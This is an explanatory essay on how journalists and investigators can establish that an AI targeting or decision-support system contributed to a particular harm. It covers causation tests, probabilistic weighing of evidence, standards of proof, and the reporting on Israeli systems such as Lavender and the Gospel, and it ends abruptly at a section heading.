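# How outsiders establish that an AI system contributed to a specific harm

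## What has to be proved, and how firmly

Armed forces, police departments and public agencies use artificial intelligence to help decide whom to strike, arrest or refuse. When such a decision kills or ruins someone, outsiders such as journalists, human rights investigators and open-source researchers (who work from public videos, satellite images and records) often try to find out whether the software contributed. The best evidence would usually be the system's log of its inputs, outputs and users' actions, but outsiders rarely get it. They work from interviews, contracts, wreckage, casualty lists and official statements, and occasionally from files made public by a leak or court order.

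A claim that an AI system contributed to a specific harm needs evidence linking the two, and such claims tend to go wrong by lacking it. For example, one person establishes that an army owns a targeting program, another establishes that the army bombed a house, and a journalist connects the two in a headline without evidence that the program was used in that bombing.

### Presence, use, contribution

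The claim that an AI system contributed to a particular harm has three parts: the operator had the system (presence), the operator used it in this event (use), and its use made a difference to the harm (contribution).

In an invented example, an air force bombs a two-storey house at 09:40 one morning and kills a family of seven. A spokesman calls the house a weapons store. The air force is rumoured to have a targeting program that uses phone data, drone video and maps to rank buildings by how likely they are to hold fighters, then sends the highest-ranked buildings to an officer, who approves or rejects each one.

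The easiest thing to prove is that the force had the program. A procurement contract, a budget line or testimony from a former officer who trained on it would be enough. None of these shows that the program was at the relevant headquarters in the relevant week, since the licence may cover a trial at a distant base.

To show that an AI system was used in a particular strike, an investigator needs evidence about that strike, such as a target file containing the program's score, an account from an analyst who was on shift, or a photograph of a screen. Evidence about the campaign as a whole is weaker and much more common. If a leaked briefing shows that six in ten targets that month came from the program's list, and the investigator knows nothing else, the chance that this target did is about 60%. That is a reasonable starting estimate, but it falls far short of a finding about the strike. Marta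 Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, makes the same distinction between a campaign in which US forces used AI and one strike within it.

Finding the score in the target file would not prove that it contributed to the strike. Human analysts may have put the house on a list two years earlier, and someone may have added the score afterwards as a formality. To find out, investigators would want the older lists, the time of each entry, and some account of what the officer saw before she approved the strike.

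An investigator's confidence that an AI system contributed to a harm is the product of their confidence in each step. If they are 95% sure the system was present, 60% sure it was used if present, and 50% sure it contributed if used, they can be only 28.5% sure that it contributed (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5).

International criminal lawyers draw a similar, older distinction between crime-based evidence and linkage evidence. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual from the UN human rights office, defines both. Crime-based evidence shows what happened, who was involved, and where and when it took place. Linkage evidence connects the crime to the person responsible, who may have been nowhere near it. Open-source investigators have become very good at establishing the facts of the crime itself. They can identify the street where a video was filmed and estimate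 the time of day from the shadows. The part a program played is closer to a linkage question, and passers-by won't have filmed it because it happened on a server and a screen.

### Who answers for the contribution

Proof that the program contributed to the harm does not establish who should answer for it. There are usually at least three candidates: the developer that makes the model, the integrator that builds it into a product, and the operator that uses the product. In the invented case, these might be an AI company whose language model summarises intelligence reports, a defence contractor that sells the targeting program, and the air force.

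Suppose the house had been a militia's workshop until three years ago, and the program ranked it highly because its information was four years old. The model may have dropped a date when it summarised a report, the contractor may have placed the map's age three menus down, or the air force may have loaded an old map and ignored a warning. Test results would be evidence about the model, design documents about the product, and configuration files about the air force's conduct. An investigator may have good evidence on one of these and none on the others.

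Bo places the responsibility mainly on the operator in a case like this. She writes that these platforms let military planners choose the data behind a recommendation and have functions that flag old data. Failing to configure them properly would therefore breach the duty, under the laws of war, to take feasible precautions in attack. Her argument is persuasive about the operator, but an integrator who shipped the product with the flag turned off may still be at fault.

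### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the human in between

The invented program is a decision-support system, software that sorts data and suggests targets or actions for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, according to a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The weapon is triggered when its surroundings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user does not choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the attack.

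Once someone has shown that an autonomous weapon was in autonomous mode, little more is needed to prove that the AI contributed to the harm, because the machine picked the target. The mode is hard to prove because some of these weapons also work under manual control. UN experts reported one of them, the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, in Libya. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, whom Rešlová quotes, said that in autonomous use it "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

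With decision support, the difficulty becomes proving contribution, because a person approves the system's suggestion before a bomb is dropped. The approval step alone does not prove that the machine decided nothing, as an official may claim, or that the person approved suggestions automatically, as a critic may claim.

If the officer who approved the strike on the house pulled up that morning's drone video, rang a colleague, and came to a view she would have reached anyway, the program changed little. It probably changed a great deal if she approved the house in fifteen seconds, between two others. Even if she checked with care and in good faith, the house may have reached her desk only because the program had picked it out of forty thousand buildings. A careful reviewer who wrongly passes one harmless house in fifty will pass about ten if the program sends her five hundred of them. The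 program then made a difference to those ten households, even though she did her job.

Bo counts over-reliance on recommendations and confirmation bias among the well-known risks of decision-support systems. Both could leave traces in how long each approval took, what share of suggestions officers rejected, and which other sources they opened before deciding. Without any of these records, an investigator knows only that someone gave approval.

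In English and American law, a later human act can break the causal chain between an earlier act and a harm, but only under strict conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The later actor must act voluntarily, independently of any motive that the earlier actor supplied, and with great culpability, which usually means intent and sometimes recklessness. Negligence is not enough. An officer who approves a program's recommendation after only skimming it is probably negligent and possibly reckless, and she has acted on a reason that the program gave her. Her approval might well leave the companies' part in the causal chain intact, though that would not establish that they did anything wrong.

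### The but-for test, and where it fails

The usual legal test for causation is the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. For example, if a family died and would have lived without an AI program, the program was a cause of their deaths.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the program. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone destroys a tug's life preserver, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. Even if the life preserver had been there, the crew might not have thought to use it, or might not have thrown it in time or far enough. The same doubt arises when a targeting program fails to give a warning, because the officer might not have read it. Such difficulties are one reason some lawmakers have turned to legal presumptions of causation.

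The test also requires specifying what would have replaced whatever is removed. Without the program, the air force might have relied on analysts with paper files, a rival product, or the same program with a current map. The program may have made the strike much more likely than it would have been with the analysts, but made no difference compared with the rival product. Anyone who writes that AI caused the deaths is relying on one of these comparisons and should say which one.

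In other cases, the but-for test gives an answer that almost nobody accepts. Two fires, each big enough to burn down a house, merge and burn it down. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have burned the house down, so by the but-for test neither was a cause, a result that courts reject.

The airstrike case can have the same structure. The program flags the house, and that same morning an informer names it to an intelligence officer. Either tip alone would be enough for the air force to strike, so a government lawyer could argue, correctly under the but-for test, that the program made no difference.

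The best-known repair is to count a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Lawyers call this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In the example of the strike, three conditions are together sufficient: the program flags the house, the air force bombs any building on a single tip, and an aircraft is in range. Without the flag, the other two are not enough, so the flag counts as a cause. The informer's call also counts, because the same reasoning holds when the call replaces the flag in the set. Wright (2001), a law professor closely associated with the test, discusses it under the heading of causal contribution. An investigator has to show contribution in this sense.

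Timing can determine what counts as a cause of the strike. If the aircraft took off at 09:15 because of the program's flag, and the informer called at 10:00, after the house had been destroyed, the flag was a cause and the call was not. The time stamp in a target file can therefore be as important as the score.

Failures to act are harder cases. Suppose the program gave no warning that its map was old, and the officer never opened the panel where a warning would have appeared. Either failure alone would have kept the warning from her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts have usually held neither party liable when two omissions overlap in this way. This is awkward because many complaints about AI systems are that the machine should have caught a mistake and did not.

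A claim that a program contributed to a harm needs different evidence from a claim that its defect contributed, and this difference matters for developers. Suppose a speeding train reaches a certain spot just as a tree falls there. The train would have missed the tree at the speed limit, but it would also have missed the tree at an even higher speed. The accident arguably depended on the train's exact speed rather than on speeding as such. Some lawyers therefore ask whether the faulty aspect of an act, rather than the whole act, was necessary for the harm. By the same reasoning, the air force's use of the program may have been necessary for the strike while the program's known defect, say a weakness at reading handwritten reports, had nothing to do with it.

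The NESS test is also broad enough to count the phone network that supplied the location data and the fuel in the aircraft as causes. It identifies causes but doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

### How far one piece of evidence moves a claim

Evidence seldom settles these questions outright. It shifts the odds, and the likelihood ratio is a measure of how far. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. The rule for applying it is short:

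odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator starts out 20% confident that the air force used the program on the house. A former analyst then tells her that it did. She estimates that she would hear such an account 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, because former analysts sometimes confuse dates or generalise from other strikes. She is therefore 4 times as likely to hear the account if it is true as if it is false. Her initial confidence of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives 4 to 4, or 50%.

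Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such strikes, 20 involve the program, and those produce 16 accounts like the analyst's. The other 80 produce 16 false ones, so half of the 32 accounts are true. A fairly good witness has therefore raised the probability that the program was involved from 20% to 50%.

A second witness who is independent and just as good raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A third raises them to 16 to 1, about 94%. But if the second witness turns out to be a newspaper that repeated the first witness's account, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. OHCHR lists this problem, which it calls circular reporting, among the hazards of online material.

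The procurement contract is weak evidence that the air force used the program on the house. An air force that did so would have a contract, but so would many air forces that own such a program and picked the target by hand. If the investigator would expect to find a contract in every case of use and in 80% of cases without use, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, and her probability of use rises from 20% to about 24%. The contract may be close to conclusive evidence of presence, meaning that the air force had the program.

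These percentages are judgments, since nobody has figures for how often former analysts are right. They are still useful because they make the investigator estimate how likely she was to see the same evidence if her theory is wrong, a step that people with a good story tend to skip. OHCHR gives similar guidance without using numbers, asking investigators to develop several working hypotheses and favour none of them.

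### Standards of proof

The required probability depends on who is making the finding. A standard of proof is the degree of certainty a body must reach before it states something as established, and three such standards are common.

Reasonable grounds to believe is the lowest standard of proof considered here. It usually means that reliable and consistent information would lead a sensible, careful person to believe that the thing happened, even if another explanation remains possible. Commissions of inquiry and similar bodies have mostly adopted it, according to OHCHR. The balance of probabilities, the ordinary rule in civil courts in the English-speaking world, requires that a claim be more likely true than false. International criminal courts usually apply the highest standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Only the balance of probabilities translates naturally into a number, a probability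 above 50%. Courts have generally declined to put a figure on proof beyond reasonable doubt, though few people would set it below 90%.

In the invented case, one former analyst's account makes it 50% likely that the program was used, just short of the balance of probabilities. Accounts from two analysts would be enough to prove use in a civil court. Accounts from three would raise the probability to 94%, which might still not satisfy a criminal court. None of the analysts has yet said whether the program contributed to the harm.

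An investigating body can also apply its standard of proof to only some of its claims. A UN mission might find, on reasonable grounds, that the air force bombed the house, and then mention the targeting program in passing. Readers easily assume that the remark about the program met the same standard as the finding about the bombing.

### Rules of corroboration

Most investigators rely on rules about how many sources a claim needs, and of what kind, rather than on calculation. An annex to the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) contains an unusually full set of these rules. The panel's six members monitored sanctions for the UN Security Council. When they could not inspect something in person, they looked for multiple independent sources and gave more weight to principal actors and first-hand witnesses. They used social media material as evidence only if other independent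 or technical sources corroborated it.

For explosive attacks on civilians, the panel required at least three kinds of source from a list of ten. The list included two eyewitnesses or victims, an organisation that had investigated separately, satellite imagery, and images of damage or fragments from two unrelated sources. Five of the six members had to agree on the text, and all six had to agree on any recommendation to sanction a person or group. The panel's norm was to give those it named a chance to reply, except where a warning might endanger sources or let someone move assets.

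These are demanding rules for establishing that an explosion happened and who was behind it, but none of the ten kinds of source is specifically a record of how the attacker chose the target. The panel also accepted officials' public statements as fact if they came through official channels, unless it found evidence to the contrary. Under that rule, the panel would accept a minister's boast about his army's AI if it found nothing to contradict it.

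The panel is also unclear about its standard of proof for violations of humanitarian law. The annex gives it as "reasonable grounds to believe" in one sentence and as "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is much stricter, in the next. Readers can't tell which standard a particular finding met.

Newsrooms have no shared rules for this. A common rule of thumb is to have two independent sources for a contested fact, an editor who knows the identity of any anonymous source, and a call to the accused for comment. OHCHR says its own requirements may be more rigorous than those traditionally used in journalism and human rights advocacy. The difference is clearest when a story becomes a court case. A reporter can promise a source anonymity and keep that promise, but criminal prosecutors generally have to disclose their material to the defence. A court may protect a witness at risk, though OHCHR warns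 that nobody can count on this.

### The Berkeley Protocol

The Berkeley Protocol is the nearest thing to a common manual for open-source investigations, meaning those that rely on information any member of the public can observe, buy or request. OHCHR wrote it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and released an advance version in 2020 and the final edition in 2022. The protocol divides the work into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. The phases form a cycle because analysis usually exposes gaps, and the investigator then has to search again.

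Suppose an investigator of the airstrike finds the contractor's product page, which lists what the targeting program can do. She first judges whether the page is relevant, looks reliable, and is likely to be taken down by the company. If removal seems likely, she captures the page at once. OHCHR sets a minimum for material that may go to court: the web address, the HTML source code, and an image of the full page with the date and time. Good practice adds embedded files, metadata, the surrounding context, a note of who collected the page and from which machine, and a hash value. A hash value is a string of characters that software computes from a file. If anyone alters the file, recomputing the value gives a different string.

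Preservation starts with an untouched evidentiary copy. Analysts work on separate copies and document every change. The manual repeats IT specialists' usual advice to keep at least three copies, on at least two types of storage, with one in a different location. Storage media decay, so someone should periodically recompute the hash values of random samples. Throughout, investigators maintain a chain of custody, a record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it, so that a court can check that nobody altered it.

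To verify an item, the investigator checks who published it, what else they have posted and what reason they might have to mislead people. She examines the file for signs of manipulation and compares the content with things she can check independently, such as landmarks, the weather on the day or the name of a commanding officer.

For a claim about AI, this is of limited use. A matching hash value is good evidence that the product page has not changed since she captured it, but not that the program works as advertised, that the air force bought that version, or that anyone switched it on. OHCHR discusses algorithms mostly as something that can mislead the investigator. It says that search engines skew results and that investigators who process data with machine learning must be aware of the risk of bias. No chapter covers investigating an algorithmic system itself. Anyone using the manual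 for that purpose would have to add to its collection list, starting with the model's version and settings, the data it drew on at the time, and the screen as the user saw it.

Chain of custody is also harder to establish for a log than for a bystander's video. The concern with a video is what happened to the file between the phone and the archive, whereas a log starts out with the operator, who may have the most to lose from it and may have held it alone for months. Bo suggests that better decision logs, including audit trails on a blockchain, could be valuable to investigators. Such logs would make later tampering easier to detect, but they would not help an investigator if the operator refused to share them.

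## Testimony from people inside

Officers may talk about an AI system even when their army withholds its logs. The fullest testimony about AI targeting systems comes from Israeli intelligence officers, who described the software that helped choose bombing targets in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They spoke to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister site. The officers could explain how the army handled thousands of targets, but they seldom linked a particular strike to a particular recommendation.

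### The Gospel

The two outlets published their first investigation in November 2023. It concerned the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), a program that recommends buildings to bomb. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, including some from military intelligence or the air force who had taken part in operations in Gaza. It also uses Palestinian testimony, casualty data and official statements.

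Public statements had already shown that the army had an AI targeting system and was using it across the campaign, so nobody needed the seven sources to prove either point. The army's spokesman had announced on 2 November that the Gospel was helping to produce targets "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told an Israeli news outlet that an AI-based targeting centre made 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war, whereas the army had once made about 50 a year.

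One source who had worked in the targeting centre compared it to a factory, where staff had no time to look closely at a target and felt that their superiors judged them on output. A former officer said that a person looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Some of this testimony was out of date or second-hand. For example, a security official who had worked on targets in earlier wars began his account of the current rules with "To my understanding".

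The investigation also describes an air strike on 22 October 2023 that hit a house in Deir al-Balah and killed 21 members of the family of Ahmed Alnaouq, a Palestinian journalist. The reporters neither claim nor give evidence that the Gospel had recommended the house, but a hurried reader could easily assume it had, because the strike and the program appear in the same article. When the reporters asked about specific attacks, the military answered only in general terms.

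### How Lavender worked, according to six officers

The second investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), was about a program that marks people. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. He identifies several of them by a letter, including B., a senior officer who served in a target operations room and supplied many of the details.

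According to the officers, the army gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software learned which characteristics they shared. Abraham takes examples of such characteristics from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the elite Israeli intelligence unit. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book describes this type of machine but does not name Lavender, so Lavender may have used different characteristics.

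The software then looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost every person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

Next, people chose a threshold score above which someone became a potential target. B. said that officers lowered it on days when they ran short of targets, under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 people. B. also said that the program started to flag police officers and civil defence workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly.

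About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and judged that Lavender had been right about 90% of them. The army then allowed officers to act on the list without examining the intelligence behind it. For suspected junior militants, the one remaining check was for an officer to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Officers often did this by listening to a recording of the target's voice. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

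Lavender's list gave names but not locations, so officers copied the names into separate tracking tools, including one called "Where's Daddy?". These tools followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when a tracked man entered his family's house. An officer then marked the house for bombing, subject to a limit on expected civilian deaths. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because attacks had slowed.

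The tracking depended on knowing who held which phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, and a check for a male voice would not catch any of those mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2024) reviewed Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" and judged that such tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

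### What the figures rest on

The story's best-known figures are not equally well supported. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000. Three said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets. Two said that the army would accept killing a fixed number of civilians alongside each junior militant, but they disagreed on whether it was 15 or 20. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds, and he was describing his own routine. Other sources agreed that the check was cursory, but none of them put a time on it, so his figure is weak evidence of how long the average officer took.

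The 90% figure is hard to interpret, mainly because it depends on what counted as a correct answer. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a marked civil defence worker as correct. Sampling error matters less, since a check of 300 names would put the true figure within about three points either way.

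The error rate also depends on the threshold. Suppose 1,000 people score 90 or above and 100 of them are not militants, an error rate of 10%. Officers then lower the threshold to 80, which adds 2,000 people, half of them militants. The list now has 3,000 names and 1,100 of them are wrong, or 37%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a check made at one threshold can't establish the accuracy of a list made at another. Multiplying 37,000 by 10% to get 3,700 wrongly marked people therefore probably underestimates the errors in the list at its longest.

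The army also did not bomb everyone it marked. It said it had attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds by 10 November 2023, including tunnels, launch sites and high-rise blocks.

### The military's denial

The Israeli military accepts that Lavender exists. Four days after Abraham's article, UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, had defended using it to collect and analyse information. The dispute is over what Lavender does and how officers used it.

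In a written reply to the Guardian, which it also published on its own website, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of people the army could attack.

This contradicts the testimony, because a score for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction. The best evidence on this point is a lecture that "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the dispute began. +972 and Local Call obtained the footage and slides. He described a system that learned from known militants, rated other people by their similarity to them and helped to find commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. He said that officers ranked the results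 and set a threshold, but insisted that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing a predecessor of Lavender, since Abraham's sources said that the army developed Lavender for the current war. Even so, the lecture makes the denial of any predictive system hard to believe.

The IDF and the officers may be describing the same practice of human review. The IDF wrote that its directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful, while the officers described what they did. An army could count listening for a man's voice as the required check. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, reconciles the accounts by saying that the military describes what the tools were designed for, while the officers describe how people used them under pressure. He also notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review.

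Elliott's reconciliation is persuasive about review but not about prediction. He imagines analysts listing the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finding people who match. That is closer to the military's database than to the program in the testimony, which learned the attributes from examples.

Elliott also tries to test the claim of haste against published numbers. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time. That would leave each lawyer roughly 17 minutes per target, which is quick but 50 times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. Those 100 hours also came more than a week before the army gave officers general approval to rely on Lavender. The calculation supports the claim that the army was in a hurry, but it can't support the claim about Lavender.

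The officers and the military also contradict each other on civilian deaths. The officers described fixed allowances applied without case-by-case judgment, while the military says it assesses each strike individually and never by category. Other soldiers support the officers on this point. The Israeli human rights organisation Breaking the Silence, citing numerous testimonies from soldiers, put the allowance at about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member, according to a report in the NZ Herald. Some of those soldiers may also have talked to Abraham, so the two sets of accounts may not be fully independent.

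The military's and the officers' accounts of the bombs are largely compatible. The military says a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and the officers said it used unguided ones on junior targets. CNN had reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45% of the munitions were unguided, so both statements could be true.

### From thousands of targets to one house

Abraham's article identifies particular strikes. On 17 October 2023 the air force bombed Al-Bureij refugee camp to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, and a source said that the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths. On 2 December it bombed Shuja'iya, aiming at a battalion commander, and a source identified as B. said that officers expected to kill more than 100 civilians. Survivors of both attacks described what happened to their families and neighbours.

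However, these men were senior commanders. The officers described Lavender as a way to find junior militants whom nobody had time to investigate individually, and none said that it picked out Nofal or the battalion commander. So the strikes with identifiable victims have no reported link to Lavender, and the article gives no names, dates or addresses for the strikes that the officers did attribute to it.

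The testimony doesn't give someone investigating a particular family's death even a starting estimate of the chance that Lavender was involved. None of the officers said what share of the strikes on homes came from Lavender's list, and they disagree about when those strikes took place. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. Another source said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the army extended its tracking to everyone marked by Lavender. If a house was bombed on 5 November, Lavender is an unlikely explanation under E.'s account but a plausible one under the other source's.

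More interviews of the same kind might not solve this, because an officer who approves dozens of names a day, at 20 seconds each, is unlikely to remember one of them. C. said that if an attack fell through, officers moved on to the next target. The testimony is more useful for showing which records to request. +972's sources said that the target file for a private home states how many civilians an attack is likely to kill. An investigator or court that knows this can ask for that file, along with the person's score, the threshold on that day and the time of the tracking alert.

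If such records showed that Lavender had marked a particular junior militant, it would be fairly easy to argue that the program contributed to the harm. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so without the program the army would probably not have had the man's name.

Showing that a fault in the program contributed would be much harder. Suppose the army bombs 100 houses because Lavender marked a man in each. Each house contains the marked man and ten civilians, a ratio that A. used as an example, and everyone inside dies. At 90% accuracy, ten of the marked men are also civilians, so 1,010 civilians die. Only 110 of them, or 11%, die in houses where the program marked a civilian. The other 900 die in houses where it correctly marked a militant. On these assumptions, most of the deaths result from the decision to bomb militants at home with their families,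 and a flawless program would not have prevented them.

### The strike aimed at Ibrahim Biari

In April 2025, Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer of the New York Times reported in *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* that officials had connected an AI tool with one strike. Israeli intelligence had been unable to find Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza. Engineers in Unit 8200 added AI to an audio tool that was about ten years old. Officers listened to Biari's calls, and the tool estimated his location. Israel bombed the area on 31 October 2023 and killed him. More than 125 civilians also died, according to Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian casualties.

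This is much stronger evidence than the Lavender testimony because it includes a date, a place, a named target and an account of what the tool produced. If it is accurate, it establishes that the tool was used in a specific event and makes a good case that the tool contributed, since the officers had failed to find Biari without it.

The sources were three Israeli and American officials who had attended briefings on the events. Their accounts are weaker evidence than testimony from the person operating the system, and if all three learned of a strike from the same briefing, they amount to little more than one source. Officials' leaks about the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raise a similar problem.

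The tool's part in the civilian deaths is also less clear than its part in the strike. The death toll came from Airwars, not the officials. The officials described an approximate location but did not say that a more exact one would have saved anyone. The toll also depended on the bombs, the crowded neighbourhood and the number of deaths that commanders would accept. Two weeks earlier, according to Abraham's source, the army had bombed several buildings to kill Nofal after an "imprecise pinpointing" of his position. The source did not mention AI, so the army might also have been willing to bomb on a rough location from an informer.

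Lavender, as the officers described it, put people on a list, while the audio tool helped to find Biari, whom Israeli intelligence already wanted to kill.

### Anonymity, motive and memory

The sources in all these reports are anonymous. In a comment on Elliott's article, Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, argued against relying on them. He said that readers cannot judge whether an unnamed source is honest, unbiased or well informed, and that accusations of widespread war crimes should not rest on hearsay that no court would accept as the basis for a conviction. Elliott replied that he understood why such people stay anonymous and trusted the outlets' methods. He added that the military's own statements matched many of the factual claims.

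Cox is right about the courtroom, though journalists and UN missions work to lower standards of proof than criminal courts. Elliott's last point is weaker than it sounds. The military agrees that Lavender exists and processes intelligence about militants, but this doesn't make the disputed claims, such as the cursory review, any more likely to be true. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by an analyst at the British defence think tank, is more cautious. The analyst, who had earlier argued that the Gospel's role was limited, acknowledged that the Lavender reporting challenged many assumptions but warned that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

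The officers' mixed motives help their credibility, because people with a shared wish to discredit the army would probably have given a more uniform account. B. said he agreed to talk partly because he thought the killing would endanger Israelis in the long run. But he also defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that in war it was worth accepting the program's errors to save time.

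Several of them incriminated themselves. One said that he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. People rarely invent such things, so his admission is good evidence that the bombing took place. It is weaker evidence of the software's role, because someone who has approved hundreds of strikes has a reason to believe that a machine made the decisions. B. said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. He may well be right, but a person might also say this to reduce his own share of the blame.

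Hindsight is a smaller problem here than in many war crimes cases, since the officers talked to Abraham within six months of the events, but it still affects their accounts. The man who added 1,200 people to the tracking system said this made sense to him at the time and seemed a serious decision only in retrospect. An investigator who wants to know how officers viewed the program in October 2023 has to separate what they remember from what they have since concluded.

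Armies also divide up secret work, so that few people see all of it. The source who knew about the training data had worked with the data scientists, while B. and A. had served in operations rooms. Someone in one of these jobs may know about the other job only from colleagues. Good interviewers ask each source how they know what they claim, and attribute each claim only to sources who saw it firsthand.

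Abraham addresses some of these problems by reporting how many officers supported a claim and by printing the military's denials. His strongest corroboration is material that his witnesses did not control, above all the lecture and its slides. Files later leaked from Microsoft are similarly valuable. Repetition in other newspapers adds much less. +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the Guardian's story on Lavender is not independent confirmation.

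### Later testimony

Abraham returned to the subject in 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary he directed with Rachel Szor. The title is the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the Guardian produced the film, which premiered in Venice in September and draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier reporting.

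Twenty-four witnesses are many more than six, but they are not 24 independent confirmations, because some may have talked to Abraham for the earlier articles and he again helped choose whom to interview. Israeli leaders have called the film an invented story. When the Guardian put it online on 7 December, the military disputed its allegations about target selection and AI, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

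A Guardian editorial, published in Italian by Internazionale as *Perché Naza spaventa Israele* (2026), suggests that the witnesses did not talk out of remorse. Some are proud of what they did. They had told themselves that others were responsible. The editorial also says that Abraham and Szor risk losing their Israeli citizenship for treason, which helps explain why their sources want to stay anonymous. The Guardian produced the film, so it is not a neutral judge of it.

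The film shifts the emphasis of the earlier reporting from the program's mistakes to the deaths that officers expected and approved. *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) presents the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional, and the editorial describes a system that warned its users that large numbers of women and children would die.

The film has also revived the argument about what AI contributed to the campaign as a whole. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. He cites an Israeli newspaper's later account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel credits AI with ending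 that shortage within a month.

The timing fits, and the officers' accounts of constant pressure for more targets support him. But Netanyahu reportedly replied to the chief of staff that he did not care about targets and that the army should bring down buildings. If Netanyahu meant it, the air force might have killed as many people without Lavender, though probably different people.

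## Contracts, procurement records and leaked company files

A ministry's software purchase produces calls for bids, a contract, invoices, support requests and correspondence between staff on both sides. Most of these records date from before anyone made an accusation, so they are less distorted by guilt and hindsight than an officer's memory is. But the people who wrote them were trying to get paid or keep a server running, and had no reason to record which house an air strike hit.

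### What each document records

| Document | What it records | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | What a buyer wants, sometimes with technical requirements | A plan to buy, which falls short of presence |
| Budget line | Money set aside for a purpose | Weak evidence of presence, since the money may go unspent |
| Contract | Who sells what to whom, for how long and at what price | Presence |
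| Invoice or ledger | What the buyer paid for, and when | Presence, and some use if the supplier bills by the hour or by volume |
| Usage data | How much of a service an account consumed, by date | Use in general, seldom in one event |
| Internal message or support request | What staff knew, wanted or planned | Use by a named unit, sometimes for a named purpose |

An investigator who relies on a tender to identify suppliers can miss one. In 2021 the Israeli government published a $1.2 billion tender called Project Nimbus, to move the systems of ministries and security bodies to commercial clouds (storage and computing power rented from a company). Amazon and Google won and Microsoft lost. But according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, the defence ministry kept buying from Microsoft and used its services for "sensitive workloads" that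 no other cloud company handled.

Where governments publish their tenders and awards, investigators can search them for the names of products and agencies. They should also search for resellers, because the maker's name may not appear in the record of a sale. The Israeli army, for instance, got OpenAI's language model GPT-4 through Microsoft, so OpenAI could tell reporters that it had no partnership with the army without contradicting the sales records. Most military purchases are never published online, and outsiders learn the details only from leaks.

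### The Israeli army's account with Microsoft

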